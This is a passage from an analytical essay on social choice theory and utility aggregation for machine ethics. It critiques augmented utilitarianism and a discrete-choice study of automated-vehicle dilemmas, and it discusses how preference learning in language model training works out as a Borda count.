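| Total utility | 10 | 12 |

A classical utilitarian chooses the first policy, whereas adding up the utilities with equal weights favours the second. The theorem is correct either way, but its recommendation here looks more like giving extra weight to people who are badly off. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection" to Harsanyi's case.

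Harsanyi replied that if we represent each person's interests by their utility function and then maximise a sum of these functions, we are utilitarians, and refusing to call the numbers welfare only disguises this. Greaves reconstructs a better defence for him. She argues that before decision theory, people could say that one life was going better than another, but words such as "well-being" did not pick out one exact numerical scale. If so, there was no precise quantity for Harsanyi to get wrong. Preferences between gambles then offer a way to make the scale precise, and the remaining dispute is about the meaning of a word.

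Greaves's defence is persuasive for the nineteenth-century concept, but augmented utilitarianism is harder to defend this way. Under that framework, citizens are supposed to score events with a scientific measure of well-being in mind, and measures such as PERMA produce their own numbers. The result is two precise scales, and the machine's behaviour can depend on which one its designers use.

The scoring method can change what the car does in the braking example at the start. Ben might place a slight injury at 0.6 when asked to mark it on a line from a severe injury (0) to no injury (1). Asked about gambles, he might insist on a 90% chance of no injury before he would risk a severe one to avoid the slight one, which gives the slight injury a utility of 0.9. As before, the car mounts the pavement if it uses 0.6 and brakes if it uses 0.9. Because the car multiplies utilities by probabilities,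 von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supports using the number from the gamble. Aliman and Kester don't specify a scoring method or require citizens to consider gambles.

### Diamond's coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond argued against the assumption that society's preferences should satisfy independence. In his short reply to Harsanyi, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), he imagines a society that must choose who gets an indivisible benefit. For example, the benefit could be a dose of medicine worth 1 to either of two patients.

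| Policy | Patient 1's expected utility | Patient 2's expected utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to patient 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Give it to patient 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Society is indifferent between giving the medicine to patient 1 and giving it to patient 2. If its preferences satisfy the axioms, it must also be indifferent between either option and tossing a coin to decide who gets it. Yet most people would toss the coin, because that gives both patients a chance.

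The same problem could arise on the road. Suppose a car's utility function scores swerving left and swerving right equally, and the software breaks every tie by going left. Each swerve left gives the same total utility as a swerve right would, but a fleet of identical cars would put all the extra risk from these swerves on people on the left, who might mostly be pedestrians on the pavement.

Harsanyi answered in 1975 that valuing random selection for its own sake leads to strange policies. If a lottery makes an allocation fairer, it is unclear why society shouldn't hold a second one, since the loser would again welcome a chance. He also thought that accidents of birth and circumstance already distribute people's chances. The argument about repeated lotteries is good, but the one about accidents is weak because someone who was unlucky at birth has not had the same chance as the other patient.

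Broome answers this by describing the results more fully. "Patient 1 gets the medicine after a fair toss" and "patient 1 gets the medicine because the doctor picked him" are different results, and society can give them different utilities. Its preference for tossing the coin is then consistent with independence. Aliman and Kester's format suits this answer because U(s, a, s′) includes the action. If using a fair procedure adds 0.1 to the car's total score, the toss scores 1.1 and ranks first.

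When results are described this way, independence rules out much less. Anyone whose preferences violate it can claim that the results were different after all, so there has to be some limit on which differences count. Such descriptions also cause a technical problem for Harsanyi's theorem, which uses gambles between any results. "Patient 1 gets the medicine after a fair toss" can't be certain, because a fair toss might have gone to patient 2, but Harsanyi's proof requires society to have preferences about gambles in which that result is certain.

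Other economists have accepted Diamond's verdict and instead replaced independence with weaker conditions, obtaining social welfare functions that favour spreading chances among people. These functions can rank the coin toss as better even when the descriptions of the results leave out fairness. A machine that used one would no longer maximise the expected value of a sum, so augmented utilitarianism could not adopt this repair without giving up its basic rule.

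### Rankings without intensities

Some people would rather avoid numbers and ask citizens only to rank the options. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo rank three options as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

Ana and Cleo prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cleo prefer C to A. Majority preferences can therefore form a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785.

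Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Take any rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive ranking for society, whatever the individual rankings are. No such rule can satisfy all three of these conditions:

- **Pareto.** If everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- **No dictator.** There is no person whose preferences always prevail.
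- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Society's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x and y.

Peitler and Schlag use an example by the economist David Pearce to challenge the last condition. Four of five children in a kindergarten prefer x to y because x gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth prefers y because under x that child dies of an illness that would be cured under y. The preferences alone seem to favour x. Comparing x and y with other possibilities, such as results in which one of the other children dies, shows how much is at stake, but Arrow's condition excludes this information.

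Equation 2 uses intensities, so Arrow's theorem does not apply to it directly. But as Peitler and Schlag point out, a version of the impossibility still holds when every individual has von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences, because different people's utilities have no common unit. Equation 2 avoids this result only because someone has decided how to compare Ana's scale with Ben's.

Peitler and Schlag combine people's judgements by setting each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1, then adding up the resulting scores. Each of their two versions relaxes one of Arrow's conditions. One version takes the best and worst from the options available at the time, while the other takes them from all the options possible in the setting, including those nobody can currently choose.

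Rescaling the three citizens' scores to fit the menu has an odd effect. With only A and B available, Ana gives 1 to A and 0 to B, while Ben and Cleo do the reverse, so B wins by 2 to 1. In a third option, C, the car moves slowly and unpredictably, scoring 0.5 on safety and 0 on speed. Adding C to the menu gives these rescaled verdicts.

| Citizen | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 |
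| Ben | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Cleo | 0.43 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2.18 | 2.00 | 0 |

A now beats B, although nobody has changed their mind about either and nobody wants C. Adding C makes the difference between A and B look small for Ben and Cleo, but not for Ana. Peitler and Schlag defend letting a third option affect the choice between two others, since what is available can affect what is fair. This is harder to defend in a car, where the choice between braking and steering would depend on whether a third, worse manoeuvre was possible.

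Scaling by all possible options removes that problem and can still make a practical difference. In one of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a monopolist sells to equal numbers of students and adults. If it charges students $20 and adults $35, students gain $10,000 above what they pay and adults gain $61,250. If the law makes it charge everyone $30, the gains are $2,500 and $80,000. Adding up dollars favours the single price. After rescaling, the students' gain falls from 0.25 to about 0.06 under the single price and the adults' gain rises from 0.25 to about 0.33, so the two prices are better.

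Requiring every form function in equation 2 to run from 0 to 1 is close to this second version, and it makes scores depend on which outcomes are set as the ends of each scale. If the worst accident on the safety scale is one death, a broken leg may score 0.7, but if it is a crash that kills fifty people, the same injury may score 0.99. An expert can therefore make the car do much less to avoid broken legs just by adding the larger crash to the list of possible outcomes, unless citizens raise the weight they put on safety to compensate.

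### When people disagree about probabilities

So far we have assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. In practice, people disagree about both what machines will do and what they should do, and these two disagreements can cancel out.

Suppose a town is deciding whether to allow automated cars in its centre. Dev likes cautious cars and believes these will be cautious, while Ella likes assertive cars and believes these will be assertive. Keeping the cars out has a utility of 0 for both.

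| | Utility if the cars are cautious | Utility if they are assertive | Probability of "cautious" | Expected utility of allowing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 1 | −1.2 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Ella | −1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Sum | −0.2 | −0.2 | | |

Dev and Ella both want to allow the cars, so the Pareto principle requires the town to allow them. But the sum of their utilities from allowing the cars is −0.2 however the cars turn out, so no probability the town could adopt would make allowing them look worthwhile. Dev and Ella agree only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the facts. The economist Philippe Mongin called this "spurious unanimity".

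Different weights could reconcile the town's ranking with this particular agreement, but Mongin proved in 1995 that changing the weights doesn't work in general. If people differ enough in both their probabilities and their utilities, a society can't maximise expected utility and also respect every unanimous preference. Harsanyi's theorem avoids the problem by assuming that everyone faces the same known probabilities.

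One response is to weaken the Pareto principle, so that society must follow a unanimous preference only when people hold it for compatible reasons. Society can then average people's utilities and, separately, their probabilities. With equal weights, the town would give "cautious" a probability of 0.5 and keep the cars out. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) reviews results for societies that keep a set of probabilities instead of one. Under a weakened Pareto principle, each probability in the set has to be a weighted average of individuals' probabilities.

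In augmented utilitarianism, society supplies the utilities and the machine supplies the probabilities. This avoids Mongin's impossibility because the machine uses only people's judgements of events, not their preferences between uncertain prospects. In the town example, the machine would recommend keeping the cars out even though both residents want to let them in.

Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont gave a respectable argument for this. As Greaves reports it, people are sovereign over their tastes, but their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. If Dev thinks a tired driver is as safe as an alert one, his opinion shouldn't make the roads more dangerous. But this view is itself a normative premise, and it gives authority to whoever builds the machine's model of the world.

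In the braking example, mounting the pavement scored 0.848 and braking scored 0.77. Suppose the manufacturer's model raises the probability of a severe injury on the pavement from 0.12 to 0.22 and lowers the probability of no injury by the same amount. Mounting the pavement then scores 0.748, so the car brakes, even though the public's utilities have not changed. If the public voted on the utilities but nobody inspected the probabilities, a large part of the decision would therefore be left to the manufacturer.

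The division also assumes that citizens can keep their beliefs about facts out of their scores. Suppose Ben gives a low score to any event in which a car drives on the pavement, mainly because he thinks it is likely to hurt somebody. The machine then adds its own estimate of that danger and counts the same risk twice. Double counting is more likely when people score the whole transition than when they score only the result, because they have to judge actions as well as what follows from them. Telling citizens exactly what happened in each event would help if they can set aside what usually happens.

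### The sum or the worst-off

A sum lets large gains for many people outweigh a serious loss for a few. Rawls's *maximin* rule instead chooses the option whose lowest score is highest. In the original example, A's lowest score is Cleo's 0.41 and B's is Ana's 0.45, so maximin chooses B, as the sum does.

Maximin requires levels that are comparable between people, so that it makes sense to ask whether Ana or Ben is worse off, while a sum requires comparable units, so that a gain to Ana can be set against a loss to Ben. If Cleo adds 0.1 to both her verdicts, the sum still favours B, by 1.95 to 1.89, because both totals rise equally. But the lowest verdict for A rises to 0.51 while the lowest for B stays at 0.45, so maximin now selects A instead of B.

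The lowest score in equation 2 comes from the citizen who most dislikes the event, who may not be the person it harms. A commuter who loathes every option that slows him down could score a manoeuvre that saves a cyclist's life lower than anyone else does. Applying maximin to these scores would protect the commuter. To protect the cyclist, designers would have to apply it to people's welfare or exposure to risk, which affect equation 2 only by influencing citizens' judgements.

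Risk also raises the question of whether to apply maximin to people's expected utilities or to their final utilities. In Diamond's example, the lowest expected utility is 0 if the doctor picks a patient and 0.5 if she tosses a coin, so maximin applied to expected utilities favours the toss. Maximin applied to final utilities ranks the two options equally, because one patient goes without the medicine either way.

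Some rules fall between the sum and maximin. They transform each person's utility before adding, so that a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is. In the earlier choice between utilities of 9, 9 and 2 and utilities of 6, 6 and 6, adding square roots favours the unequal policy, by 7.41 to 7.35, while adding logarithms favours the equal one, by 5.38 to 5.09. Somebody has to decide how much priority the worst-off deserve. Aliman and Kester's curved form functions don't set that priority, because they transform each person's scores for safety or speed before adding them up, and leave the person's total as it is.

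An experiment with simulated agents gives some idea of how a worst-off rule behaves in practice. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) placed four agents on a grid where they could collect berries, eat them or throw them to one another. Eating improved an agent's health, which otherwise declined at every step. In one version of the game, each agent could harvest only its own allotment, and some allotments grew more berries than others.

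The agents learned by trial and error from numerical rewards. Woodgate and colleagues' system, RAWL·E, added 0.4 to an agent's reward when its action improved the well-being of the worst-off agent, and subtracted 0.4 when the agent could have done this but did not. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers reduced RAWL·E agents' rewards for finding and eating berries from 1 to 0.8. The comparison group's rewards had no adjustment for the worst-off agent, but agents in both groups earned 0.5 for throwing a berry to another agent. The researchers ran 2,000 simulations for each group, each lasting up to 50 steps. These are the averages for the allotment game.

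| Measure | Comparison group | RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest well-being of any agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Inequality of well-being (0 is perfect equality) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Berries eaten by all agents | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The differences in well-being and inequality were statistically significant, and the improvement for the worst-off agent was very large. The difference in berries eaten was not significant, and the gain in survival was significant but tiny. RAWL·E agents more often learned to throw berries when they were healthy and a neighbour was doing badly.

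The experiment shows that directing help towards the worst-off can raise total well-being when the alternative is poorly directed help. Agents in the comparison group pursued their own rewards, with a bonus for throwing berries to anyone, including agents who already had plenty. They were not trying to maximise total well-being, and a group that succeeded in doing so could not, by definition, have had a lower total than RAWL·E. The experiment doesn't test what happens when helping the worst-off conflicts with maximising the total. A berry in this game improves health by the same amount whoever eats it, so helping the worst-off agent takes little from the others.

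Woodgate and colleagues chose maximin because they did not want their agents to copy a society's existing norms, which may be unjust. They therefore take their standard openly from moral philosophy, whereas Aliman and Kester take theirs from citizens' judgements. They could also use one formula to calculate every agent's well-being from its health and berries, and show all the agents the results. The formula put every agent's well-being on a common scale, which Ana, Ben and Cleo lack.

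## Estimating the function from people's choices

Equation 2 needs a weight from every citizen for every consideration, and few people could say how much weight they give to a pedestrian's age. In their 2025 vehicle study, Gros and colleagues instead asked people to choose between described events and calculated which weights would best explain the choices. This kind of survey, called a discrete choice experiment, spares people from reporting their own priorities, but choices about imaginary events may differ from real choices, and people may fall back on shortcuts when a task is complicated.

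### The survey

The researchers recruited 89 people on campus and dropped two after checks for inattention. Of the 89, 78% were students and 80% were aged 18 to 24. Nobody was over 54, and only 8% relied mainly on a car to get around.

Each event had six attributes, with four levels each: physical harm, psychological harm, the moral responsibility of the person harmed, that person's age, the legality of the car's action, and environmental harm. Each participant answered 24 tasks drawn at random from a pool of 30. A task offered two actions by the car, plus a "no choice" option in which the car did nothing. Here is the study's sample task, with the scores that the finished function gives it.

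| Attribute | Option 1 | Score | Option 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Minor injury | −0.03 | Minor injury | −0.03 |
| Psychological harm | Low distress | −0.19 | Low distress | −0.19 |
| Responsibility | Victim of outside factors, such as a push | −0.91 | Not responsible | −0.72 |
| Age | Over 80 | −0.48 | 20–49 | −0.63 |
| Legality | Minor infraction | −0.58 | Severe violation | −0.99 |
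| Environmental harm | High | −1.00 | Minimal | −0.34 |
| Total | | −3.19 | | −2.90 |

The function ranks option 2 slightly above option 1. Option 2 involves a severe violation, such as running a red light, but option 1 does much more environmental damage.

### From choices to scores

The scores come from a multinomial logit model. It assumes that every option has a value V, which is the sum of the coefficients for its levels, and that people choose the option with the highest V after a random error has been added to each. The probability of choosing A is then

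P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B) + e^V(N))

where N is "no choice". Between A and B alone, only the difference in V matters. If there is no difference, each option has a 50% chance. A difference of 1 gives the better option 73%, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Software then searches for the coefficients that make the participants' actual answers most probable.

Gros and colleagues fitted two such models. Twelve of the 30 tasks were critical, meaning both options involved a severe injury or a death. The other 18 were non-critical, with a minor injury or none. These are the coefficients for critical tasks.

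| Attribute | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | not used | not used | Severe injury: 0.45 | Death: −0.70 |
| Psychological harm | not used | not used | Moderate distress: −0.99 | Severe trauma: −1.54 |
| Responsibility | Full: 0 | Partial: −1.40 | None: −1.89 | Victim of outside factors: −1.47 |
| Age | Over 80: 0 | 50–70: −0.33 | 20–49: −1.77 | Child: −1.30 |
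| Legality | Fully legal: 0 | Minor infraction: −1.71 | Moderate infraction: −1.24 | Severe violation: −1.87 |
| Environmental harm | Minimal: 0 | Low: 0.49 | Moderate: −0.41 | High: −0.60 |

The complete function has two stages. If only one option involves severe injury or death, the function picks the other, regardless of their other features. If both options do, or neither does, it adds up each option's coefficients from the critical or the non-critical model, respectively, and picks the option with the higher total.

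No task in the survey mixed the two kinds of harm, because Gros and colleagues expected participants to always avoid the severe harm, which would make every other attribute look irrelevant. This is a sensible way to measure the other attributes, but it gave the 87 participants no chance to accept or reject the first-stage rule. That rule is based on behaviour in a pilot study, and the only pilot they describe had ten participants.

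Some participants' comments suggest they might have rejected the first-stage rule. One trade-off they described was accepting the death of someone over 80 to spare a child a lifetime of post-traumatic stress. If the child's physical injury is minor, the rule requires saving the older person instead.

### A death scores better than an injury

Suppose a car must hit one of two people. One is over 80 and ran onto the road without looking. He would die, and the accident would cause severe trauma, which in this study can include trauma to people close to him. The other is 30 and on a crosswalk. She would suffer a severe injury and moderate distress. Either manoeuvre would be legal and do minimal environmental harm.

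| Attribute | Man over 80 | Woman of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | −0.70 | 0.45 |
| Psychological harm | −1.54 | −0.99 |
| Responsibility | 0 | −1.89 |
| Age | 0 | −1.77 |
| Total | −2.24 | −4.20 |

The function selects the option with the death. The first-stage rule doesn't prevent this, because it groups severe injury with death. The model also predicts that about 88% of people would make the same choice between these two options.

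The man's outcome is worse by 1.70 on physical and psychological harm combined. The woman's age (1.77) and her lack of responsibility (1.89) would each outweigh that difference alone, so the car would hit her only if it ignored both.

Some people would defend this choice, since a disability at 30 can last for fifty years and the man caused the danger. The same coefficients have an implication for traffic rules that is harder to defend. The penalty for a minor infraction, which in the study's example is briefly crossing into a bus lane to avoid an obstacle, is 1.71, while the penalty for a death is only 1.15 more than for a severe injury. With everything else equal, a car following the function would kill somebody while obeying the traffic rules rather than enter a bus lane and severely injure them.

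The participants are unlikely to have wanted this. All of them said that physical harm should always count, while 13% said the same of legality and 21% said that legality should never count. It is more likely that the survey could not measure these coefficients well than that people's choices revealed a respect for traffic law that they didn't acknowledge.

### What the coefficients can tell us

The positive coefficient for severe injury does not mean that participants thought injuries were good. Every option in a critical task involved either a severe injury or a death, so choices between A and B could show only how much worse participants considered a death than a severe injury. Coefficients of 0.45 for injury and −0.70 for death predict the same choices between A and B as −0.55 and −1.70, because both pairs differ by 1.15.

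The non-critical model shows the same arbitrariness more clearly. Its four coefficients for responsibility add up to −2.20, and so do the four for age, the four for legality and the four for environmental harm. The equal totals almost certainly come from the software, which has to return one set of coefficients when infinitely many fit the data equally well. Equal totals are a typical result. Only differences between levels of the same attribute are meaningful. For example, harming a child scores −0.80 and harming someone over 80 scores −0.48, a difference of only 0.32.

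An arbitrary zero doesn't affect comparisons between two events with one victim each, but it would become dangerous if a designer extended the function to crashes with several victims. Adding up the physical-harm coefficients person by person would give three severe injuries 1.35 and one severe injury 0.45, so the car would rank the crash with three injuries as better. The survey's levels didn't specify how many people were hurt, although the number of lives was among the strongest influences on choices in the Moral Machine data.

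A second problem is that the survey had only 12 critical tasks. The critical model has to estimate 14 differences: one for physical harm, one for psychological harm, and three for each of the other attributes. Choices between A and B in 12 tasks can determine at most 12 combinations of these differences, however many people answer. Any further information has to come from "no choice" answers, which made up only 72 of the 2,088 answers to tasks of both kinds. The attribute levels can combine into 1,024 different critical events, which form more than half a million possible pairs, and the function ranks the two events in every pair.

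With so few tasks, some levels tend to appear together, and the model can't separate their effects on people's choices. The estimates are then highly correlated, so an error in one goes with an error in another. Gros and colleagues found 13 pairs of estimates with a correlation above 0.8 in absolute value in the critical model, and 30 in the non-critical model. The estimates for moderate and severe legal violations had a correlation of 0.93.

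Gros and colleagues partly interpret these correlations as psychological, for example as evidence that participants mentally grouped different breaches of the law. But a correlation between two estimates mainly reflects how well the tasks separated them. They allow for this explanation in one case, the correlation of 0.76 between the estimates for harming a victim of outside factors and for moderate environmental damage.

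The difference between two correlated estimates can be reasonably precise even when each estimate is not. The coefficients for people aged 20 to 49 and for children have standard errors of 0.63 and 0.66, and their correlation is 0.82. The difference between them is 0.47 with a standard error of about 0.39, so the apparent priority of adults over children could easily be chance. A car using the published function would still give adults that priority. Nearly all the participants were young adults, and none was old enough to be in the age group that the function protects least.

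### How good is 63.8%?

To test the function, Gros and colleagues first removed or merged some of the most highly correlated and least significant coefficients, leaving about 14 in each model. They divided the answers into five parts, fitted the models to four, and predicted the fifth. Repeating this for each part gave an average accuracy of 63.8%, ranging from 57.5% to 66.6%. They excluded "no choice" answers, so guessing would have been right half the time.

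Guessing is a fair minimum, but even the best function of this kind could not reach 100%, because it makes the same prediction for everyone and the participants disagreed. Gros and colleagues measured their agreement at 0.29 using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. If participants chose A and B about equally often overall, an alpha of 0.29 means that two participants who answered the same task disagreed about 35% of the time.

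That would happen if 77% of people chose the more popular option in every task, since 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 is about 0.35. A single function could then predict at most 77% of choices. If people agreed much more on some tasks than on others, the maximum would be lower, possibly as low as 65%. The maximum is probably at least 70%, because in a separate check for tiredness a model predicted about 70% of early, middle and late choices alike. The tested function's improvement over guessing is therefore between half and about 70% of the largest improvement possible.

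This is a respectable result for a simple model, but it supports the published function less than it seems to. The accuracy figure is for the reduced models, not the ones with the coefficients above. The five parts contained 417 or 418 answers each, which indicates that the researchers split the data by individual answer rather than by task. The models had therefore already learned from other people's answers to the same tasks. The test doesn't show how well they would predict choices in a new situation, which a car would need to do.

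The models had a McFadden's rho-squared of 0.43 for critical tasks and 0.46 for non-critical ones, which Gros and colleagues call a strong fit. This measure compares each model with one that gives A, B and "no choice" a probability of one third each, but people chose "no choice" only 3.4% of the time. If A and B were equally popular, a model based only on that rate would already score about 0.26, so more than half of the reported fit may have nothing to do with ethics.

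### Why these six attributes

Gros and colleagues initially drew the attributes from biomedical ethics. In their earlier questionnaire study, they compared a car that must risk injuring either a child or an adult to a doctor who has enough medicine for only one of them. They took moral responsibility from the argument that patients who caused their own illness, for instance by smoking, can forfeit a claim to treatment. They took age from the "fair innings" rule, under which everyone should have an equal chance to live a certain number of years, and people who have already lived that long have less claim to care.

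The comparison with medicine makes the normative assumption that harming someone needs no stronger justification than failing to help them. A doctor who gives the medicine to the child fails to save the adult, whereas a car that steers towards the adult injures somebody who might otherwise have been safe. Many people think that harming someone does need a stronger justification. If they are right, a rule that is acceptable for sharing out medicine may be unacceptable for steering a car. None of the six attributes records whether the car stays on course or turns towards the victim, and the finished function leaves out the option of doing nothing.

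Gros and colleagues acknowledged that fair innings is controversial and included it in the list to see whether people considered it relevant. For the choice study, they kept the five attributes that participants had consistently rated most relevant and added environmental harm, which participants had suggested. But people can find a fact relevant to a decision without thinking that a machine should be allowed to use it.

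The scoring method also favored attributes tested in more scenarios, because the researchers used each attribute's highest average score across its scenarios.

In the choice study, only 19% of participants thought the six attributes completely defined how an automated vehicle should decide, while 33% thought they did not and 48% answered "maybe". Suggested additions included harm to the car's occupants, social status and damage to the vehicle. Each omission is a judgement by the researchers, even if they made it only to keep the survey short. A function with no attribute for damage to the car gives no weight to avoiding it, even if the public thinks it should.

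The model also adds up the effect of each attribute independently of the others. Several participants said that responsibility mattered less to them when the person was a child. The model can't represent this, because full responsibility has the same coefficient at every age. Gros and colleagues suggest testing such interactions in future, but that would require many more tasks.

### What the German rules forbid

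Rule 9 of the German commission's report, BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), bans distinguishing between victims by age in unavoidable accidents. The survey presented its tasks as unavoidable dilemmas, so its age coefficients conflict directly with this rule.

The rules were ethical recommendations, not law. Since 2021, however, Germany's Road Traffic Act has prohibited automated vehicles from weighting lives by personal characteristics when danger to one life or another is unavoidable. A manufacturer could not lawfully use the fair innings coefficients in such a case in Germany, regardless of public support for them.

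It is less clear whether a car may use age to predict injuries. The same impact is more likely to kill someone of 85 than someone of 25, and Rule 9 also says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. But the fair innings coefficients use age to make the same injury count for less when the victim is old, not to predict injuries.

Other rules challenge the critical model as a whole. Rule 8 says that real dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, depend on the particular situation, and that responses to them cannot be programmed in a way that is ethically beyond question. The commission explains that a human driver who killed one person to save several would act unlawfully but would not necessarily be culpable. Courts judge culpability afterwards, based on the special circumstances, and the commission thought such judgements could not readily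 be turned into a general rule in advance. Rule 7 gives the protection of human life top priority when legally protected interests conflict, which is hard to reconcile with letting a bus-lane infraction outweigh the difference between injury and death.

Many participants questioned whether people who are more to blame should suffer worse injuries, and many were unsure how to apply judgements based on age. Yet age affected their choices. Gros and colleagues describe this as a gap between stated principles and practical choices, and they base their function on the choices. This assumes that a forced choice is a better guide to what a machine should do than the principle a person endorses on reflection. That may sometimes be true, because it is easy to endorse a principle when nothing is at stake. But when people favour their own group in a quick decision, we don't usually conclude that they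 approve of favouritism.

### Choices without gambles

Calculating expected utility requires numbers that reflect people's choices between gambles, but the participants chose only between events that were described as certain. A difference in logit scores therefore measures how reliably people choose one certain event over another, not how much risk of a worse event they would accept for a chance of a better one.

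This difference can change which manoeuvre the car chooses in the earlier example. The first manoeuvre would certainly kill the man over 80, which scores −2.24. The second would severely injure either him or the woman of 30, with equal probability. His injury with moderate distress scores −0.54 and hers scores −4.20, so the second manoeuvre has an expected score of −2.37. The car therefore chooses the first and kills the man. Suppose that questions about gambles would have given the woman's injury a utility of −3.90, with the other two numbers unchanged. The second manoeuvre would then score −2.22, and the car would choose it. We can't determine from the participants' answers whether to use −4.20 or −3.90.

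Some participants asked for information about uncertainty. Gros and colleagues reply that the car would take it into account when estimating the attributes. The car can estimate how likely an injury is, but that estimate won't show how people value a 50% chance of that injury.

The first-stage rule conflicts with expected utility more deeply. It gives absolute priority to avoiding severe injury, and so breaks the continuity axiom.

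The rule also needs a threshold, since few manoeuvres in traffic carry no risk of severe injury. Gros and colleagues propose classifying situations as critical or non-critical by the probability and size of the harm, and they warn that the car could misclassify situations in grey areas. Suppose the threshold is a 1% chance of severe injury. One manoeuvre has a 1.1% chance, and another has a 0.9% chance but will certainly break a child's arm. Under the rule, the car must break the child's arm to reduce the risk of severe injury by 0.2 percentage points.

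A large but finite penalty for severe injury would avoid this jump and satisfy the axiom. But to set the penalty, researchers would have to ask how many minor injuries, or how much risk, people would accept to prevent a severe injury, and the survey did not include those questions.

### One model for everyone

Gros and colleagues fitted each model to all 87 participants' answers together, whereas equation 2 requires estimating each person's weights first and then adding them up. Each model treats all the answers as if they came from one person with fixed values who sometimes makes random errors. When two people disagree because one cares about age and the other doesn't, the model counts their disagreement as error.

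Gros and colleagues acknowledge that people legitimately hold different values, and they describe the resulting function as the "central tendency" of preferences in their sample. But there are several ways to find the centre of a group's preferences, and they can lead to different recommended actions. Fitting one logit model is therefore itself an aggregation rule, even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

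Researchers have worked out what this rule does in language model training, where developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer and fit a logit model to the results. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that when people differ in ways the model ignores, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, provided that every pair of options is compared equally often and each option has its own score. The Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

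In the proof, u(a) is the fitted score of option a, p(a, b) is the share of people who choose a over b, and s is the logit curve, which turns a difference in scores into a probability.

1. At the best fit, the predicted and actual results for each option must have the same total: Σ s(u(a) − u(b)) = Σ p(a, b), where both sums run over every option b. We can include a itself by counting it as half a win on both sides.
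2. The left side is the same increasing function of u(a) for every option. An option with a larger total on the right must therefore have a higher score.
3. The total on the right is the option's average number of wins against the others, which ranks the options in the same order as the Borda count.

Here is an example with five people who always choose the option they prefer.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
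| Utility for each of three people | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Utility for each of two people | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Total utility | 4.80 | 2.30 | 1.90 |
| Borda points | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Fitted logit score (with A set to 0) | 0 | 0.31 | −1.24 |

Option A has the highest total utility, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But the logit model ranks B first and predicts that 58% of people will choose B over A, although 60% choose A. B ranks first because people always choose it over C. If the survey had never included C, the model would have ranked A first. Whoever chooses the survey's options can therefore change which of the others ranks first without changing anyone's preferences.

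The theorem doesn't apply exactly to the vehicle study, which compared only 30 pairs and gave scores to attribute levels, not to whole options. But similar to the first step of the proof, the fitted coefficients make the predicted number of chosen options with a certain level, such as a severe violation, match the actual number. When people have different values, the coefficients that achieve this depend on which levels the researchers put side by side. A different set of 30 pairs could therefore give a different function, even with the same participants and unlimited data.

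### How much utility pooling can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang ask how bad the result can be for people on average. They assume that each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to their own logit model. The parameter β measures how consistently people choose. Someone whose utilities for two options differ by 1, the maximum, picks the better option with probability 1/(1 + e^−β). A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. In the example above, the averages are 0.96 for A and 0.46 for B, so choosing B gives a ratio of about 2.1.

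They compared several ways of training language models:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits one logit model to everybody's comparisons and trains the language model to score highly on it. Direct preference optimisation does much the same in a single step. For large β, both have a distortion of at least about β.
- Developers usually also penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The distortion of both methods can then grow exponentially with β, or without any limit, depending on how the developers choose the pairs for comparison.
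- Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy, possibly a random mixture of answers, that no other policy beats in a head-to-head vote. Its distortion is about β/2, and no method that uses only such comparisons can guarantee less.

The guarantee gets worse as people become more consistent, because inconsistency reveals how strongly they feel. Someone who is almost indifferent between two options will often switch between them, while someone with a strong preference rarely will. If everyone always picks their favourite, a slight preference looks the same in the data as a strong one.

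These are worst cases, and real groups may lose much less. The limit for pooled models without a penalty is the closest to the vehicle study, because the car picks the option with the highest score. The result also depends on putting everyone's utilities on the same scale from 0 to 1, so it relies on the same interpersonal comparison as equation 2. But if we accept that comparison, collecting more choices of the same kind will not remove the problem.

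### Modelling each voter

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), by Noothigattu and colleagues, uses the choices of about 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website to fit a separate model of each visitor's weights. In principle, a car facing a new dilemma could use these models to predict how every visitor would rank its options, and then combine the predicted rankings by a vote.

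This approach treats people's disagreement as real and makes the aggregation rule explicit, so people can argue about whether to use majority voting, the Borda count or something else. They need to argue about it because, in the five-person example, majority voting picks A and the Borda count picks B.

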